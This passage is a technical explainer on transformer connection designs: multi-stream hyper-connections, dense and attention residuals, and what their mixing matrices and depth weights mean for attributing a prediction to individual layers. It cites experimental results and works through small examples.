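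The training objective can influence how the streams specialize. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues, 2026) describes text-search models in which half the final streams were trained to match documents by their words and the other half by their meaning. The two halves became increasingly different in the last few layers. When both tasks used all the streams, the streams stayed highly similar throughout. Separate streams also gave better search results, and this advantage remained when mixing was fixed at the identity, so it must have come from how blocks read from and write to the streams.

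The value of mixing also depends on whether researchers remove it before or after training. Alimaskina and colleagues trained models with mixing in only every sixth layer, and perplexity on held-out text of the same kind barely changed (26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model, 24.51 to 24.54 in the larger one). The 41% increase in DeepSeek-V4-Flash comes from removing matrices after the rest of the model had learned to rely on them. It shows that this trained model depends on early mixing, but a model trained without it might do nearly as well.

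Xie and colleagues first added learned mixing, which lowered the loss by 0.022, and then learned reading and writing, which brought the total reduction to 0.027. In that order, mixing brought most of the benefit of hyper-connections, but learned reading and writing might have brought much of the same benefit without mixing. They didn't report results for that case.

### What near-identity mixing means for attribution

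If mixing were exactly the identity, whatever a block wrote to stream 2 would stay in stream 2. We could follow each stream by its number from layer to layer, and a block's share would depend only on its write weights and on how the output combines the streams. The late layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash come close to this. Zhao and colleagues report that the entries of the mixing matrices in layers 22–42 differ from the identity by 0.009 on average. With four streams, each stream therefore takes about 1.8% of its new content from the other three at every sublayer. These small amounts add up, so after 42 sublayers only about half of what a stream held at layer 22 would still be in that stream.

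Ignoring late mixing therefore does little harm to the model's average predictions, but it could assign much of a block's output to the wrong stream. The effect on a logit depends on how unequally the final step weights the streams. There is little reason to risk this error when calculating shares, because the matrices are only four by four and multiplying the recorded ones takes little compute.

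In the early layers, ignoring the mixing would be a much larger error. Using the average matrices there is a better approximation, since the model predicts text almost equally well with them. We could then calculate the routes between streams once and reuse them for every token, although the read and write weights would still vary. But perplexity is an average over many tokens, so the recorded matrices are safer for a single prediction.

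Some newer models avoid the problem. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams and fixes the mixing matrix at the identity, so nothing moves directly from one stream to another. Information can still change streams when a block reads from one and writes its output to another, but that output counts as the block's own share.

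## What changes when each layer chooses which earlier layers to read?

Hyper-connections let a layer choose among a few running sums. Some transformers go further and give each layer a separate weight for every earlier output, which brings back a form of dense wiring. Each weight is usually a single number rather than a matrix as in a DenseNet, so we can look up how heavily layer 20 weights layer 3's output. These numbers alone don't show which layers produced an answer, because they leave out how large each earlier output was and what the reading layer did with it.

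### From fixed to input-dependent weights

DenseFormer (2024) gives each layer a weighted combination of the earlier layers' outputs, using weights that are learned during training and are the same for every input. MUDDFormer (2025) computes new weights for every token, with separate sets for attention's queries, keys and values and for the residual. A layer can therefore take its values mostly from layer 2 and its keys mostly from layer 9. DeepCrossAttention (2025) also uses weights that depend on the input.

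*DAGFormer* (Yang, Hao and Zhai, 2026) compares several of these designs, trained on the same data. With 300 million parameters, the loss was 3.808 for an ordinary transformer, 3.745 for DenseFormer, 3.649 for MUDDFormer and 3.544 for DAGFormer. In DAGFormer, a small separate network reads the tokens and computes all the weights on earlier layers before the main network runs. Each layer then adjusts its own weights slightly.

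The Kimi Team found no benefit from DenseFormer, which had a loss of 1.767 compared with 1.766 for an ordinary transformer. But using fixed weights in their own design lowered the loss to 1.749, so fixed weights can help, though the details seem to matter.

### How attention residuals work

In ordinary attention, a token looks back at earlier tokens. Attention residuals apply the same idea to depth, so that each layer looks back at the earlier layers' outputs for the same token. Counting every attention or feed-forward sublayer as a layer, the input to layer $l$ is

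$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp(q_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i))}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp(q_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j))}$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $q_l$ is a learned vector called the query. RMSNorm rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. The weights are always positive and add up to 1. If three sources have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The query stays the same for every input, but the weights still vary because the outputs do.

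All the queries start at zero, so each layer initially reads a plain average of everything before it. A later layer receives the output of layer 3 only if it gives that output some weight or if a layer in between has passed the information on, because no running sum carries old outputs forward.

The full version has to keep every layer's output, which takes a lot of memory and communication when training is spread over many machines. A lighter version divides the layers into groups, which the Kimi Team calls blocks, and stores one sum per group. Each layer then chooses among the embedding, the sums of the completed groups, and the running sum of its own group. In a model with 32 sublayers, the loss was 1.737 for the full version, 1.746 with groups of four, and 1.766 for an ordinary transformer.

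The Kimi Team also trained a model with 48 billion parameters and 54 sublayers in groups of six. It matched or beat an ordinary model on all 15 benchmarks. It scored 74.6 against the ordinary model's 73.5 on MMLU, and 44.4 against 36.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, has since used attention residuals in Kimi K3. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses them, with groups of eight.

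### Which layers do the models read?

The Kimi Team averaged the 32-sublayer model's learned weights over many tokens. Each layer usually gave the most weight to the previous layer's output, much as wide DenseNets favour nearby layers. The embedding received some weight at every depth, especially in attention sublayers, which spread their weights more widely than feed-forward sublayers. A few layers also gave weight to much earlier outputs. In the grouped version, for example, the last two pairs of sublayers gave noticeable weight to early groups.

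Some sources received a high weight whatever the input was. Such a weight reflects a general tendency of the model, so a reader can learn little about the current prompt from it.

Layers normally give most of their weight to recent outputs, but distant outputs matter more than one would expect from their weights. The Kimi Team trained a version in which each layer could read only the embedding and the eight most recent outputs. Its loss was 1.764, so the restriction removed nearly all of the improvement over an ordinary transformer.

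A single weight per layer can also hide differences between features. Colour features might be most useful from layer 3 and shape features from layer 9, but the layer has to read both in the same proportions. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) tested this by cutting each trained query into four slices and computing the weights each slice would produce alone. The average KL divergence between these weights and the shared ones was 0.27 in a model with 100 million parameters and 0.70 in one with a billion. With random queries, it was only 0.04 and 0.10.

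With a billion parameters and eight slices, giving each slice its own weights lowered the loss only slightly, from 2.759 to 2.754. On a second collection of web text, however, the model with shared weights did worse than an ordinary transformer of that size, while the model with separate weights still did better than the transformer.

The Kimi Team had concluded that a layer's output is relevant as a whole or not at all, because using 16 slices raised the loss from 1.746 to 1.752. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later result, since Luo and colleagues also found that 16 slices did worse than four or eight. In the billion-parameter model on their main dataset, 16 slices also did worse than shared weights.

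### How the choice of sources changes the weights

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, argue that attention residuals stop being selective in deep layers. In their 28-layer model, the largest weight fell to about 0.2. They blame this on the sources, which they describe as cumulative states that all contain the same earlier outputs and therefore look alike. Their alternative reads only the change that each layer or group made, called a delta, and adds the result to an ordinary residual stream:

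$$a_l = h_{l-1} + \sum_i \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$$

The largest weight was then about 0.6. Deep layers often put more than half their weight on one particular early output, and they gave the embedding an unusually large share.

The explanation is doubtful, because the Kimi Team's formula already uses individual outputs. The grouped version starts a new sum after each group, so the sums of different groups don't share outputs either. Luo and colleagues had to write their own implementation of attention residuals, and their multi-head paper describes the sources as individual outputs.

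The two sets of weights also aren't comparable. In the delta version, the residual stream already contains every earlier output once, so the total coefficient on output $i$ is $1 + \alpha_{l,i}$. A layer that gives an output a weight of 0.6 therefore reads it 1.6 times as strongly as an output with a weight of zero. Without the stream, a largest weight of 0.2 among 28 sources leaves an average of 0.03 for the others. The layer then reads the top source almost seven times as strongly as a typical one, so by this measure the apparently flat weights are more selective.

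This may also explain why the delta version favours early outputs. The residual stream already carries recent outputs to each layer, so the layer can use its weights to strengthen older ones. Without the stream, it would have to put some weight on recent outputs to receive them at all.

The delta version predicted text better in their experiments. With 7.6 billion parameters, perplexity was 17.43 for an ordinary transformer, 18.58 with attention residuals and 16.00 with deltas. But these models were trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens. In *Depth Memory*, which used 100 billion tokens from the same dataset, attention residuals lowered the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 9.48 to 9.26. The flat weights may therefore result from the implementation in the first experiments or from short training, and we shouldn't assume that Kimi K3 has them.

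### Is a depth weight an attribution?

The score in the attention-residual formula depends only on the direction of an output, because RMSNorm removes its size. The Kimi Team included RMSNorm to keep large outputs from taking all the weight. If layer 3's output became ten times as large, layer 20 would give it the same weight but receive ten times as much from it. So, as in a DenseNet, a large weight needn't mean a large contribution.

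Suppose the final step reads a weighted sum of three sources, each with two numbers. The first number in the sum is the "cat" logit. For simplicity, we leave out the final normalisation.

| Source | Weight | Output | Size of output | Size of contribution | Added to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.3 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Layer 1 | 0.1 | (6, 8) | 10 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2 | 0.6 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

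Layer 2 has the largest weight but adds nothing to the "cat" logit, and layer 1 contributes the most despite having the smallest weight. The embedding lowers the logit even though its weight is positive, so a source's weight doesn't show whether it raises or lowers the logit.

The last column is the equivalent of direct logit attribution. We calculate a layer's share as in a residual network, then multiply it by the weight the final step gives that layer. This also works in the grouped version, because each group is a plain sum of its layers, which all get the same weight. As before, the shares are exact only for the weights and normalisation scale recorded in that run.

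For a layer in the middle of the network, the size of an earlier layer's contribution isn't enough to show how much effect it has. The middle layer multiplies its input by learned matrices, which may discard most of it. If layer 20 receives a large vector from layer 3 but layer 20's matrices respond only to other directions, layer 3 has no effect through that link.

The weights also show only direct reading. If layer 19 copies an edge detected by layer 3, and layer 20 reads only layer 19, the weight from layer 20 to layer 3 can be almost zero even though layer 20 relies on the edge. Multiplying the weights along every route through the network, as attention rollout does for tokens, would include indirect reading, but it assumes that each layer passes on what it reads unchanged. Here, each layer computes a new output from what it reads and stores that instead.

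Cancellation also works differently. In a residual stream, if one block writes 5 in the "cat" direction and another writes −5, no later block can detect either. With attention residuals, a layer that gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.1 receives 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The two cancel only for layers that weight them equally. Erasing old results is also less necessary in such a model, as in a dense network. If some of the opposing shares in ordinary transformers come from clearing space in the stream, opposing shares should be smaller in these models.

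### What happens when researchers change the weights?

Yang and colleagues changed the weights on earlier layers in trained DAGFormer models without retraining the models. These weights can be negative. Each one applies to the whole state after an earlier layer, including what that layer passed on from the layers before it, so a large weight on layer 5 doesn't mean that layer 5 computed the information.

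Setting the quarter of the weights with the smallest average size to zero raised the loss of the 300-million-parameter model by 0.27, about as much as DAGFormer had gained over an ordinary transformer. Removing half raised it by about 1.8. Many small weights can therefore matter a great deal together, at least in a model that has learned to rely on them.

Yang and colleagues also tested how much the weights need to vary with the input. Replacing the planned weights with their average for each position in the text raised the loss by at most 0.005, but replacing the layers' own adjustments with their average raised it by 0.27 to 0.75. Someone who looked only at the plan would see a graph of the network but miss most of what is specific to the current token. They examined the graph only in aggregate and leave open whether a person could understand it for a single input.

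The Kimi Team's model with fixed weights suggests something similar, since it achieved more than half of the reduction in loss (0.017 of 0.029). If much of the benefit comes from a pattern that hardly depends on the input, then we should explain a single prediction by looking at how the weights for that input differ from their usual values.

These experiments all measured average loss. To find out whether depth weights explain individual predictions, we would have to remove single links between layers. Attention residuals make this easy, because we can stop layer 20 from reading layer 3 while other layers continue to read it. We could then rank the links by weight, by size of contribution and by gradient score, and check which ranking best predicts how much the logit changes when each link is removed.

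In the full version, rescaling the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again makes no difference, because each layer normalises its input, which cancels any common factor.

Patching requires more care, because a patched output also gets a new score. Suppose two sources have scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If we replace the first output with one whose score is 0, both weights become 0.5. The patch changes the first source's content, but it also makes the layer weight the second source about four times as heavily. Repeating the test with the original weights held fixed would separate these effects.

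Luo and colleagues released two models that would suit some of these tests. They added a sliced version of the delta design to an existing model with 8 billion parameters, then trained it and an unmodified copy further in the same way on the same data. The modified model scored 50.2% on GSM8K and the unmodified one 47.0%. Since both started out making identical predictions, researchers could check whether lenses and ablations give similar results in the two. However, the modified model keeps its residual stream, so this comparison can't show what happens when a model loses it.

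### Does losing the single stream make a model harder to interpret?

There is good reason to hope that attention residuals will make models easier to interpret. Attention between tokens is one of the few parts of a transformer that people can read directly, since it shows which tokens a head attends to. Depth weights similarly show which earlier layers a layer draws on. Attention residuals also keep the layers' outputs separate, whereas a residual stream adds them into one sum that researchers have to untangle.

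A weight on a token is easier to understand than a weight on a layer. We know what "Dallas" means when a head attends to it, but if layer 52 reads layer 18, we still have to find out what layer 18 wrote.

The more serious concern is that the bottleneck state is no longer one vector per token. With full attention residuals, as in a dense network, researchers would have to search every earlier output before concluding that the model has lost a piece of information.

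When each layer chooses which earlier layers to read, it is harder to show that information is gone but easier to find out where it came from. A probe on the residual stream after layer 18 may be reading what any earlier layer wrote. If the probe reads only layer 18's own output, layer 18 must have written the information, although it may have copied it from elsewhere.

The grouped version partly restores the single stream. The table shows how many vectors per token hold everything later layers can read in a model like the Kimi Team's, with 54 sublayers in groups of six.

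| Design | After 27 sublayers | After all 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 1 | 1 |
| Attention residuals, grouped | 6 | 10 |
| Attention residuals, full | 28 | 55 |

The six vectors are the embedding, four completed sums and one running sum. Only the running sum changes while the model works through a group, so we can study the group's six sublayers as a small residual network that can also read from a fixed list of older vectors. Patching all six vectors at every token is still manageable. However, by probing a completed sum we can only trace information to a group, not to one layer within it.

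*Depth Memory* proposes another compromise, which keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a fixed-size memory that layers can query for earlier outputs. The state no longer grows with depth, and the model predicted text slightly better than one with attention residuals. The stream was still necessary, because the model did worse than an ordinary transformer when its layers received only what they retrieved from memory. But the memory mixes the outputs of different layers together again, which loses the main advantage of attention residuals for interpretation.
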